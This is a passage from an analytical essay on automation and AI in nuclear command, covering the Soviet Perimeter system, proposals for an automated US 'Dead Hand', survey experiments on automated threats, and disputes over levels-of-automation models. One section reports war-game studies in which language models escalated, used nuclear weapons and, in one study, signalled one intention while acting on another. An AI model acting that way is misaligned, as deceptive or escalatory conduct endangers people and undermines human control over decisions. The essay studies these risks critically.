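|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.066 + 0.014 | about 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.332 + 0.137 | about 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 |

At 10 percent, the person seems to control nearly half the outcome without looking at any evidence. Someone who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would get a perfect score.

The formula can also give this person the same share as an expert. Suppose the machine is wrong in 10 percent of cases, equally often in each direction. An expert who reversed exactly those errors would always be right. Someone who reversed 10 percent of the results at random would be right only 82 percent of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. Both would have a share of 0.47.

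The flaw arises because the formula attributes to the person everything the machine's output doesn't explain. Douer and Meyer assume the combined system has no random noise. This matters less for their simulated weapon, whose rational operator would never reverse a result at random, but matters a lot if someone applies the formula to real behaviour. The score measures a person's influence but not their judgment, which effective control also requires.

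A low share isn't necessarily a bad sign either. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a cheese factory in Israel where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and needs cleaning. The alert was right about 99.98 percent of the time. Obeying a false alert ruined the milk and cost 5,040 shekels, while checking a tank that was empty cost 750. Even an operator who suspected a false alert should therefore have obeyed it, which made the operator's share zero. Managers who read about a case where obeying a false alert had ruined a tank of milk still held the operator largely or fully responsible.

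In nuclear warning, acting on a false alert would be far more harmful, so checking alerts could be worthwhile even if the machine were almost always right. Crews with no time to check could, like the dairy operator, have no real influence but still take all the blame.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, partly address the flaw by scoring influence and judgment separately for a single past event. One measure compares the person's final belief with what the machine's information alone would have suggested and with what the person's own information alone would have suggested. Petrov would probably score close to 1, because the alert pointed to an attack and he ended up near his own view. The other measure rates how reasonable the action was given everything the person knew, so a random reversal that went against the evidence would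 score badly. Calculating this second measure requires someone to decide how bad a mistaken launch would be compared with failing to respond to a real attack. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also accounts for the consequences of decisions and what each party knew.

The original formula also doesn't work for nuclear launches, because no US warning has led to one so far. The outcome has never varied, so the formula would divide zero by zero. It would be more useful for the smaller judgments that warning crews make every day. Researchers could record how well the software's output predicts the confidence level a crew reports, and check whether the crew's share of the variation falls over the years. To find out whether a fall was harmful, they would also have to record how often the crews' corrections were right.

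### Advisers have always shaped what leaders believe

Presidents have always relied on other people's analysis, which is also an objection to this case. According to NYU DRI, US specialists on the Kremlin during the Cold War studied whom the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trusted and who influenced Konstantin Chernenko, a later leader. A trusted adviser can leave out inconvenient reports or describe an exercise as an attack. If this doesn't take control away from the leader, it is unclear why software that does the same would.

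The objection is a good one against the claim that the president would lose control, but the warning crew could still lose a great deal of it. Petrov had influence because he did the analysis himself. If software did it, much of that influence would pass to the people who chose its training data and alert thresholds, probably years earlier and without knowing what the crisis would look like.

Critics also reply that AI can help far more people write than a human adviser can. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel used the GenAI.mil service within five months. A fault in a widely used model could affect reports from many offices at once.

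Leaders also know more about their advisers than about software. A president may know that a general tends to exaggerate, but a model's reasons are harder to examine, and the president may not know that a model was involved. Some human advice is just as hard to trace, since intelligence reports often pass through many offices and don't name their sources. Disclosure rules could let leaders know when a model was involved, but they wouldn't make its reasoning clear.

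Correlated error is probably the most serious difference. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on the same models lose the variety of views that would let them notice what the models miss. If NORAD and STRATCOM had used the same model, their agreement that an attack was under way would have provided little extra evidence of one.

People make correlated errors too. In 2002, most US intelligence agencies wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Software differs from people in degree, and the difference depends on how the military uses it. A narrow program in one warning centre, whose crew can still see the raw data, may be no worse than a specialist adviser. The risk is greater if every command uses the same model, but the Pentagon could reduce it by having one team assess each warning without that model. This would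 cost money and require staff, and the team might be slower, but if it reached the same conclusion as the model, that would be real evidence that the conclusion was correct.

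## The case for automating selection or launch

People who disagree about AI in missile warning nearly all agree that a person should decide whether to launch. A small minority argues that a state may have to automate that decision too, or at least prepare to. They cite as precedent the Soviet Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand.

### How Perimeter worked

By the early 1970s, Soviet planners had decided to absorb an American missile attack and retaliate with whatever survived, rather than rely on launching before the missiles landed (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). They therefore didn't have to trust an early warning, but they needed a launch order to reach the surviving missiles even if the attack had killed everyone authorized to give it.

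The Soviet procedure separated preparing to launch from launching. In peacetime, Podvig writes, the forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a later order. Because this command launched nothing, they could issue it on fairly weak evidence. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still choose not to respond. The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to issue the launch order itself, but only after confirming nuclear explosions and establishing that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

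Podvig uses the name Perimeter for one way of sending that order, by command missiles that would transmit it straight to the silos. Other writers, including Thompson (2009), whose *Wired* article is the best-known account, use it for the whole arrangement. According to the passage quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), the system lay semi-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. If they indicated a nuclear strike on Soviet soil, the system checked whether its links to the leadership still worked. If not, it gave a man in a hidden bunker the authority to retaliate, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of the *Wired* article.

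| Function | Stage | Who or what performed it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the system on | Decision selection, because it authorizes a later launch | Political leaders (Podvig) or the General Staff (Blair) |
| Sensing shock waves, radiation and air pressure | Information acquisition | Sensors |
| Concluding that explosions have occurred and the leaders are gone | Information analysis | Automatic devices, perhaps with a crew's assessment |
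| Deciding to retaliate | Decision selection | The duty crew, in most accounts |
| Sending the order by command missile | Action implementation | Largely automatic |
| Firing the surviving ICBMs | Action implementation | Automatic, without local crews (Blair) |

On this reading, the machine checked conditions and passed authority to a person, who still had to act on it. But the accounts conflict on how much that person decided.

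*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, describes it as more automated than other accounts do. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. Electronic devices would detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications, then assemble a launch order with unlock codes. Communications rockets would record the order, fire themselves and transmit it to the missile fields during a 30-minute flight.

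Blair also described a test on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an ICBM in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka. This is good evidence that action implementation was highly automated. It is much weaker evidence about the decision to retaliate, since officers started the exercise and nobody could test the system's response to real nuclear explosions.

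Podvig describes a less automatic system and writes that the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown. Soviet documents show that in the 1980s officials discussed a mode in which the reserve post would launch automatically once its conditions were met. They would have switched it on during a period of danger and told the adversary, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. Too few leaders supported the idea, and according to the documents the system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that someone in the chain would still have had to assess the situation.

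The two versions may be closer than they sound. A crew member who turns a key is performing a mechanical procedure, but he can refuse. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system, told Thompson that he didn't know whether he would have launched. Thompson also pointed out that the crew would have a checklist, and that soldiers train to follow checklists. The crew would have had formal authority to launch, but their actual control would have depended on what they could learn from inside a bunker with dead phone lines. Podvig's documents are better evidence than interviews of what the leaders approved, but they don't show how much control the crew would have had in practice.

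Perimeter could also have made a mistaken launch less likely. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), argued that the Soviets built it partly "to deter themselves". A leader who is confident of retaliation even after his death has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. If Petrov had reported an attack in 1983, Soviet leaders could have issued the preliminary command and waited for explosions that would never have come. Automating the end of the chain can therefore reduce the damage from a false warning, as long as the system launches in response to explosions rather than warnings. Blair was less reassured. He thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis.

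The system is still in use. In September 2026, The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) described the expansion of an underground command centre at Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei* reports that between 2018 and 2024 the army bought the site more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers. But Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, objected that Russia could not reactivate a system it had never deactivated, and saw no sign that the basic principles had changed. We can infer from these purchases that Russia values the bunker, but not whether software has taken over any of the crew's role.

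### An American version

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two US deterrence specialists, want the United States to consider going further than the Soviets did. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons, especially stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, are shrinking the time available to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. They quote a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

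Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives to AI. The United States could build forces and communications able to survive a first strike, but this would mean accepting many American deaths before responding. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could put missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had equally little time to respond and would perhaps agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin thought each option had serious drawbacks and proposed AI instead. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. The system would detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces to carry it out.

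About five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* gave more detail. A newly elected president would study possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would then identify an attack and show the president the response closest to the one chosen earlier. This is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the machine recommends and the president decides. In automatic mode, the software would match the attack to a response and authorize it without further approval, which is level 7 or higher. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary about the change.

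Lowther and McGiffin say this would avoid giving AI decision-making authority, because the president would have chosen every response. They have a point that a decision made calmly with advisers could well be better than one made in a few minutes by someone who has never practised, since presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises. But the president would have chosen only a set of if-then rules, and the software's identification of the attack would determine which rule applied. If the software mistook a limited strike for a massive one, it would order the wrong response while following the president's instructions exactly. In automatic mode, nobody would check the information analysis before the software selected a response, so an error in analysis would lead to an error in selection.

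Another difference from Perimeter is that the proposed American system could respond to weapons still in flight, whereas the Soviet reserve post had to confirm nuclear explosions. To guard against false alarms, Lowther and McGiffin propose having several algorithms of different designs assess the same function. The data would move forward only if all the algorithms agreed; otherwise a person would step in. This would protect against errors peculiar to one algorithm, but not against false data that all of them received or a fault that corrupted the message after they had finished, as the failed chip did in June 1980. The hardest cases would also go back to a person, who would have less time to decide because the algorithms had run first.

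The 2019 article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that AI might ease the time problem "to a small degree", and that a system could not learn nuclear war by repetition as a program learns the board game Go. They mostly wanted planners to admit that time was running short, and said that choosing AI over the other options was not their main concern.

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst and historian, disputed that premise. He pointed out that a long-range glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ICBM, so it gives leaders more warning, although its target is harder to predict. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, could threaten ports but not STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines off the coast had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. American missile submarines at sea would survive all of these weapons.

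O'Brien's answer on glide vehicles is convincing, but it doesn't deal with the six-minute cruise missile, which Lowther and McGiffin described as still in development. That missile is also a problem for their own proposal, because software that chooses a response instantly is no use if the sensors never detect the attack. A trigger based on explosions would still work, but the speed of the choice would then matter much less.

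O'Brien also doubted that a machine could interpret the evidence reliably. A Go program always has the exact position of the pieces, but in a crisis an adversary would feed false data to the sensors and attack the networks that connect them. He had no objection to using AI in analysis. He cited a Soviet ship that American intelligence photographed in 1962, first at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the photographs only in January 1963, after the missile crisis, and he thought software might have done it in time. To deal with the danger of losing the president, he preferred simpler measures, such as mobile command posts, sealed instructions aboard submarines, and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft.

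### Whether an automated threat is more believable

Lowther and McGiffin want to deter an attack on the United States, but a state could also use an automated system to coerce others. The reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country would usually be irrational, which makes the threat hard to believe. A leader who visibly handed the launch to a computer could no longer back down, so the threat would be easier to believe.

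In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. The first used 800 members of the public in September 2023, the second about 1,060 in February 2024, and the third 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This first warning didn't mention using nuclear weapons.

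They then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries. Putin kept control of the launch in one form, while in the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The automated form also said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Members of the public saw one of the two forms, while the MPs saw both in random order.

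In the first experiment, participants put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. Twenty percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the threat Putin controlled. Participants also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely under automation.

In that version, participants were told that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment left out this sentence and the matching one about Putin. The automated threat was still more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

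The MPs gave a stranger result:

| MPs' average answer | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs found the automated threat no more credible than the one Putin controlled, but they were slightly less willing to defy it. Support for defiance was about 9 percentage points lower, equivalent to ten or eleven people in the sample of 117. In theory, a government should give way if the harm it would suffer from nuclear use, multiplied by the probability it assigns to that use, is greater than what it would lose by giving way. Automation is supposed to work by raising that probability, but the MPs' estimates hardly changed, so the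 theory doesn't predict the drop in defiance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

A year later, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarized the work for a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They write in the introduction that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down". This is true of the first public sample but oversimplifies the responses of the MPs, whose opinions matter more in a real crisis. They write in a later heading that nuclear automation works only "to some extent", which is closer to the results.

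Most of the total effect came from making an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, so a leader could get much of the benefit without automation. In the first experiment, such a threat raised the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35 to 56 percent, and cut support for defying it from 54 to 45 percent.

Participants in the scenario also knew for certain that the system was on, which a real leader would not. A driver in a game of chicken can see the other driver throw out the steering wheel, but an adversary can't easily see whether software has an override. And if both sides automate, neither can back down. An exchange in August 2025 gives little encouragement to anyone hoping to use such threats. Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”* recounts that former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Donald Trump how dangerous the "legendary" Dead Hand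 could be, and Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to move. This was a much weaker threat than the one in the survey, because Medvedev was posting on Telegram and had not announced that anyone was switching the system on.

### Language models as decision-makers

Automatic mode would follow rules that a president had approved. Some researchers have studied a more radical option, letting language models choose freely in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-generation models run imaginary countries and pick actions from a list that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The models tended to build up arms and escalate, sometimes abruptly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

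Those models are now several generations old. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer ones against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, and let them signal one intention and then act on another. The models used nuclear weapons in most of the games, though all-out attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to concessions. If that carried over to real advice, a government that consulted such a model about an automated threat might be less likely to back down than Schwartz and Horowitz's MPs.

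Games like these can show that a model restrained in ordinary conversation may not be restrained in a war game, and they let researchers compare models under the same conditions. They can't give the probability that a working system would launch, because the model may respond as if the exercise were fiction, and the results depend on the prompt and the list of actions. To show that models are more aggressive than people, researchers would also need people to play the same game.

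A fielded system would probably fail in different ways from those seen in the text-based games. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, software identifies an attack from sensor data and looks up a response, so its typical error would be misreading a sensor track, which the games don't include. The games are more relevant to software that advises staff, such as the models Peters wants for predicting Chinese reactions, because a tendency to escalate could show up in the advice.

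### Fear of decapitation and the order of adoption

If states automate mainly to handle more data, AI should enter sensing and analysis first, but a state that mainly fears losing its leaders may want to automate launch. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz put this fear first among the reasons for doing so, and add that fast conventional warfare could make it worse.

The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that virtually all the Soviet officials interviewed had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. Better sensing would have helped little. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders several more minutes, and more satellites would not have changed the timing much. The effort was better spent on making sure that an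 order got through.

Even so, "downstream first" describes the Soviet case only loosely. The Soviet Union began a major programme of early-warning radars in the late 1960s, and Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). The Soviets had automated some of the sensing long before they heavily automated the sending of the order, though they did not hand attack assessment to machines first. As far as the documents show, they did not automate the choice itself.

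A government that fears decapitation can delegate launch authority to officers instead of automating it. Blair wrote that, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, the United States gave military commanders authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's, but officers checked them. Delegation requires leaders to trust their officers with the authority in advance. A government that feared its own generals as well as a foreign attack might prefer a system that gave nobody the power to launch until sensors reported explosions.

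## The case that the four-stage model does not fit nuclear command

When US presidents gave commanders advance authority to retaliate, control over a possible launch shifted substantially without any change in automation. The four-stage model can't represent that shift because it divides a task between one person and one machine, such as an air traffic controller and a program that predicts collisions. Nuclear command involves many people at several posts, and how much each of them controls depends on the others as well as on the software. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens knew they were simplifying, and acknowledged in 2000 that real stages overlap. The objection is that in nuclear command the simplification hides some of the most likely failures.

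Official US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions rather than four stages. Shanahan lists them as situation monitoring, decision-making, force direction, planning and force management. Situation monitoring corresponds roughly to sensing and analysis, decision-making to selection, and force direction to execution. Planning and force management (which includes training crews and maintaining equipment) happen mostly before any warning and have no matching stage, yet they determine which options the president will see and how quickly the forces can move.

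### One judgment, two stages

Any one of the four stages can itself contain all four. In the first attack characterization, a warning commander has to report no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way. Choosing among these is decision selection for the commander, but the president receives the choice as information. Likewise, the president selects a response, but a missile crew receives the order as a message, which they compare with the code in their safe and accept or reject.

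The level of automation therefore depends on whose task an analyst rates. Suppose software proposes "high" and sends the report once the commander approves. This is level 5 automation of selection if the analyst rates the commander's task, but for the president's task the software is an analysis tool whose output an officer has checked. An official could truthfully testify that no AI takes part in choosing a response, even though the officer who reports the attack is approving a machine's choice.

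Defenders of the model can, in principle, deal with this by rating each person's task separately and naming the person. But four people and four stages give sixteen ratings, and none of them shows how one person's output affects the next person's judgment.

### Warnings that change the evidence

The four stages also seem to run in one direction, from sensing to execution. Paul Bracken argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that the American and Soviet warning and alert systems had become so closely coupled that they could behave like one system. Each side watched the other's forces and might raise its own alert level in response.

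A false warning could trigger real military movements that seem to confirm it. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip caused a false warning, and US bomber crews started their engines. If Soviet intelligence had noticed, Soviet commanders might have dispersed some of their forces as a precaution, and US satellites would then have detected those movements. The published records of that night describe no such reaction. But if it had happened, checking the sensors would not have exposed the error, because the satellite data would have been accurate.

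Software could overstate the odds of an attack if it tracked an adversary's forces but not US forces. Suppose, for illustration, that an adversary moves its missile launchers out of their bases in 80 percent of cases when it is preparing an attack, and in 4 percent of ordinary weeks. Seeing the launchers move should then multiply the odds of an attack by 20 (0.80 divided by 0.04), for example from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 50. Now suppose the adversary also moves its launchers 80 percent of the time when it sees US bombers getting ready, whether or not it is planning an attack. After a US alert, the movement is then no evidence of an attack, and the odds should stay at 1 to 1,000. A program that didn't know about the US bombers would overstate them twentyfold.

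To avoid this, the program would need up-to-date information about US forces. Saltini and colleagues describe separate software systems for tracking the readiness of US nuclear forces and for assessing threats. A table of stages lists the bomber alert as an action near the end and the launcher images as inputs near the beginning, so nothing prompts a designer to connect them.

A crisis can also lead a country to change its own sensors. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents in nuclear organisations, describes how the United States turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba as an improvised source of warning during the 1962 missile crisis. The operators were running a test tape that simulated an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they mistakenly reported a missile heading for Florida.

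Prepared options can influence analysis too. Warning crews have to work out who is attacking, how heavily and against what, partly because the prepared responses depend on the answers. An event that fits none of the planners' categories may end up in the nearest one. In Saltini and colleagues' account, targeting software takes its data from warning and decision support, but targeting could also affect the data that warning systems collect. If a target list gave priority to mobile launchers, satellites would spend more time watching them and detect more movement, even if the launchers were behaving as usual.

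Shanahan expects AI to make such effects harder to trace. He writes that "even seemingly minor downstream errors could produce disproportionate upstream consequences" once several AI models are connected, and that time pressure could turn unnoticed errors into tightly coupled feedback loops. He has no measurements, and he doubts that any current simulation could capture the whole system in a real crisis. These limits also make it hard to show that the loops are harmless.

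### Several posts, councils and shared equipment

The four-stage model has one operator, who either knows what is going on or doesn't. On 3 June 1980, NORAD's screens and Strategic Air Command's showed different information, so it makes no sense to ask how much situation awareness "the operator" had. The discrepancy helped officers spot the error, and it existed only because people at more than one post were watching.

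Adding posts doesn't always make the system safer. Sagan argued that backups and safety devices make an organisation more complicated and can cause accidents. The June alarms fit his argument well, because the faulty messages came from a routine that NORAD used to check that its lines were working.

Delegation makes it uncertain who the operator is. Bracken suggested that the president might act less as a trigger than as a safety catch on triggers that other people hold. Blair's *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) criticised analysts for counting weapons while neglecting how easily an attack could disrupt the command system. If an attack cut off the leadership, an officer who had been assessing the warning might have to choose the response. Software designed to inform that officer would then be advising the person who decides, so the same software would belong to a different stage.

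India and Pakistan may have no single decision-maker, even in peacetime. Saltini and colleagues describe India's Nuclear Command Authority as having two tiers, a Political Council chaired by the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's prime minister leads its National Command Authority, but they describe the Strategic Plans Division, a body within it, as the authority on nuclear matters both in practice and in law. Sheridan and Verplank's scale assumes one person who approves or vetoes. At level 6, where the machine acts unless the person objects in time, the outcome could depend on whether one council member's objection was enough to stop it.

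A council might catch an error that a lone president would miss, or its members might each assume that someone else had checked. Saltini and colleagues also say that both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre and have less infrastructure, which raises concerns about single points of failure. With fewer command posts, there would also be fewer chances to notice that two screens show conflicting information.

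Another difficulty is that one piece of shared equipment can have several jobs. The E-3 Sentry, a US radar aircraft, detects both low-flying aircraft and missile launches. BAE Systems is developing a data link for the US Navy that will carry surveillance data and commands between ships, aircraft and unmanned vehicles. Saltini and colleagues include it among the systems that feed nuclear decision support and expect the next version to use AI, though BAE doesn't mention AI. Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many more outside NC3 feed into them or could.

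The model defines risk as the probability of an error multiplied by its harm, so a system used for both conventional and nuclear missions has more than one level of risk. A filter that wrongly discards, say, one detection in a thousand might be good enough for tracking cargo planes but not for missile warning. The office that buys the filter may consider only cargo planes. Saltini and colleagues note that separate organisations with different priorities develop the conventional and nuclear parts, so perhaps nobody would be responsible for rating the risk of the filter's nuclear use.

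### The dispute over levels

Human-factors researchers have argued about levels of automation for years, mostly without nuclear weapons in mind. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning the debate over how to define levels of autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reports that the board's task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics was unanimous. The board's main reason was that a mission consists of many changing, overlapping functions, and that people and computers may share each one differently from moment to moment.

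This argument is stronger against giving a whole system one level than against the four-stage model, which rates each function separately. The board wrote that people often misinterpreted Sheridan's levels. It mainly objected to the Pentagon's using them as a development plan in which each new system should reach the next level.

Bradshaw and colleagues argued that levels of automation can't always be put in order, because "autonomy" can mean either what a machine is able to do without help or what people allow it to do without permission. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more than their controllers let them, because the consequences of a mistake were so serious. People can also give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. This could be true of a warning program that issued alerts by itself but had never encountered a real attack, and a single number for its level of automation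 wouldn't show the problem.

They also criticized what researchers call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else the same. Software that cleared routine launches, for example, would also deprive people of the practice they got from doing that work.

David Kaber of North Carolina State University, who helped develop one of the best-known sets of levels of automation, reviewed the problems with such levels in a 2018 position paper. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he discussed criticisms that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and do not address the right design question. But Kaber wanted to repair the approach with more detailed models. He thought that levels were useful to designers and that designers shouldn't discard them without a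 replacement.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) pointed out that only four of the 18 studies in the main meta-analysis supporting the model had used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They also cited a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had trained pilots to use a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. Several airlines gave it up because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids in combinations that don't form a hierarchy. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone had found levels useful, nobody said they had.

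One answer is to use several ladders, one for each stage or function, as the four-stage model does. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that with enough ladders, researchers end up describing each system individually and can no longer predict anything about the next one. This is the most important part of the dispute for nuclear command, because the model's advice to automate sensing and analysis heavily, but selection only moderately, is useful only if results from other systems apply to it.

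### Four studies in nuclear plant simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning based much of their scepticism on studies in realistic simulators of nuclear power plants, mostly at a research laboratory in Halden, Norway. They wanted to test the "lumberjack" prediction that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes performance worse when the automation fails, because operators have lost track of what is happening. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they summarised their reanalysis of four older experiments.

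| Experiment | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation | Counts and durations of automatic activity did not reproduce the experts' ratings; almost any classification was possible |
| 2002, first | Participants worked alone with procedures automated to different degrees | Routine work became more efficient; no effect on handling failures, awareness or workload |
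| 2002, second | Licensed operators carried out procedures at four levels of automation | Awareness rose with automation; no effect on workload; operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack prediction |
| 2009 | Automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed | Experts examined 17 probable cases of operators losing track, but the expected fall in performance was absent |

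The 1998 result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to rate a nuclear command system. The researchers could not find an objective way to say which scenarios were highly automated, even though they had detailed logs of what every automatic device did, which an outsider trying to rate NORAD's software does not have.

The first 2002 experiment is harder to interpret because one slide describes the participants as licensed operators, another says they were mostly engineers, and they didn't have to use the automated procedures. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) used the second, more realistic experiment as their main evidence against the lumberjack prediction that awareness declines as automation increases. Awareness improved with automation in that experiment. The overall test for this effect was right at the usual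 threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05), though a test for a steady upward trend showed a large effect.

Christopher Wickens, one of the three people who proposed the four-stage model, has defended it twice. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), an invited reply published in the same issue as Kaber's paper, he argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues then examined the simulator experiment in detail in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

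The best point is that the automation never failed. The operators used a computer system that guided them through testing the plant's pressure relief system. The fault was a valve that didn't close, and the computer guidance kept working, so it is unsurprising that better guidance didn't make people worse at dealing with the valve. A proper test would have removed the guidance or made it recommend a wrong step.

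They also objected to the measure of awareness. It tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, but not whether they knew what those readings were at the time. A person can know that the state of a valve matters and still be wrong about whether it is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition, which might have been too few to detect a difference, and it didn't measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings of how far they had lost touch with the process followed the lumberjack prediction, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight.

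These are serious faults in a study meant to refute the model, but they aren't evidence that the model works for professionals in complex jobs. Wickens and colleagues accept that this remains an open question. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, provides some support from another complex control setting. Workload fell as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal operation, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But a middle level provided much of the benefit.

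Neither side has tested missile warning crews. The nuclear plant experiment also involved carrying out procedures, while the main worry in missile warning is a machine's judgment about what is happening. The studies are a good reason to distrust confident predictions in either direction about how more automation would affect NORAD's crews.

The argument over the valve is relevant to the 1980 alarms. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses how the idea of an automation failure becomes harder to use as the boundaries of the system expand. In June 1980, the computer that analysed NORAD's sensor data worked correctly throughout, so an analyst would find a dangerous automation failure only if the system's boundary included the messages to other posts.

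### The warning step as a set of dependencies

Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote the 2013 article with Bradshaw, worked with him and others to develop an alternative called interdependence analysis for teams of people and robots. Designers break a job into parts and list who could do each part and who could help. They then work out what the people and machines need to observe and predict about each other, and how one could redirect another. The aim is to design those connections along with the machine.

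The table applies a simplified version to the first attack characterization, for which crews have three minutes. The division of work is partly hypothetical, because the government does not publish the current procedure in this much detail.

| Part of the job | Who does it | Who could catch a mistake | What they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise missiles in the satellite data | Software | Warning crew | A view of what the software discarded |
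| Make sure the data are live | Software | Staff running tests or operating the sensors | A way to tell every post that a test is in progress |
| Judge whether an attack makes sense now | Warning crew | Intelligence staff | News of foreign exercises and of US alerts |
| Send the assessment to other posts | Communications computer | Sender and receivers together | A comparison of what one sent and the other received |
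| State a level of confidence | Commander | Other commanders on the call | The reasons, and whether their own evidence is independent |

The stage table puts all of this in one row, "information analysis", and lists warning teams as the people who act. Dividing that row into five parts shows that two of them depend on people outside those teams. If the staff running a test can't warn the crew, a realistic simulation may look like an attack, as happened in November 1979. The table leaves these people out because they neither analyse the warning nor decide anything.

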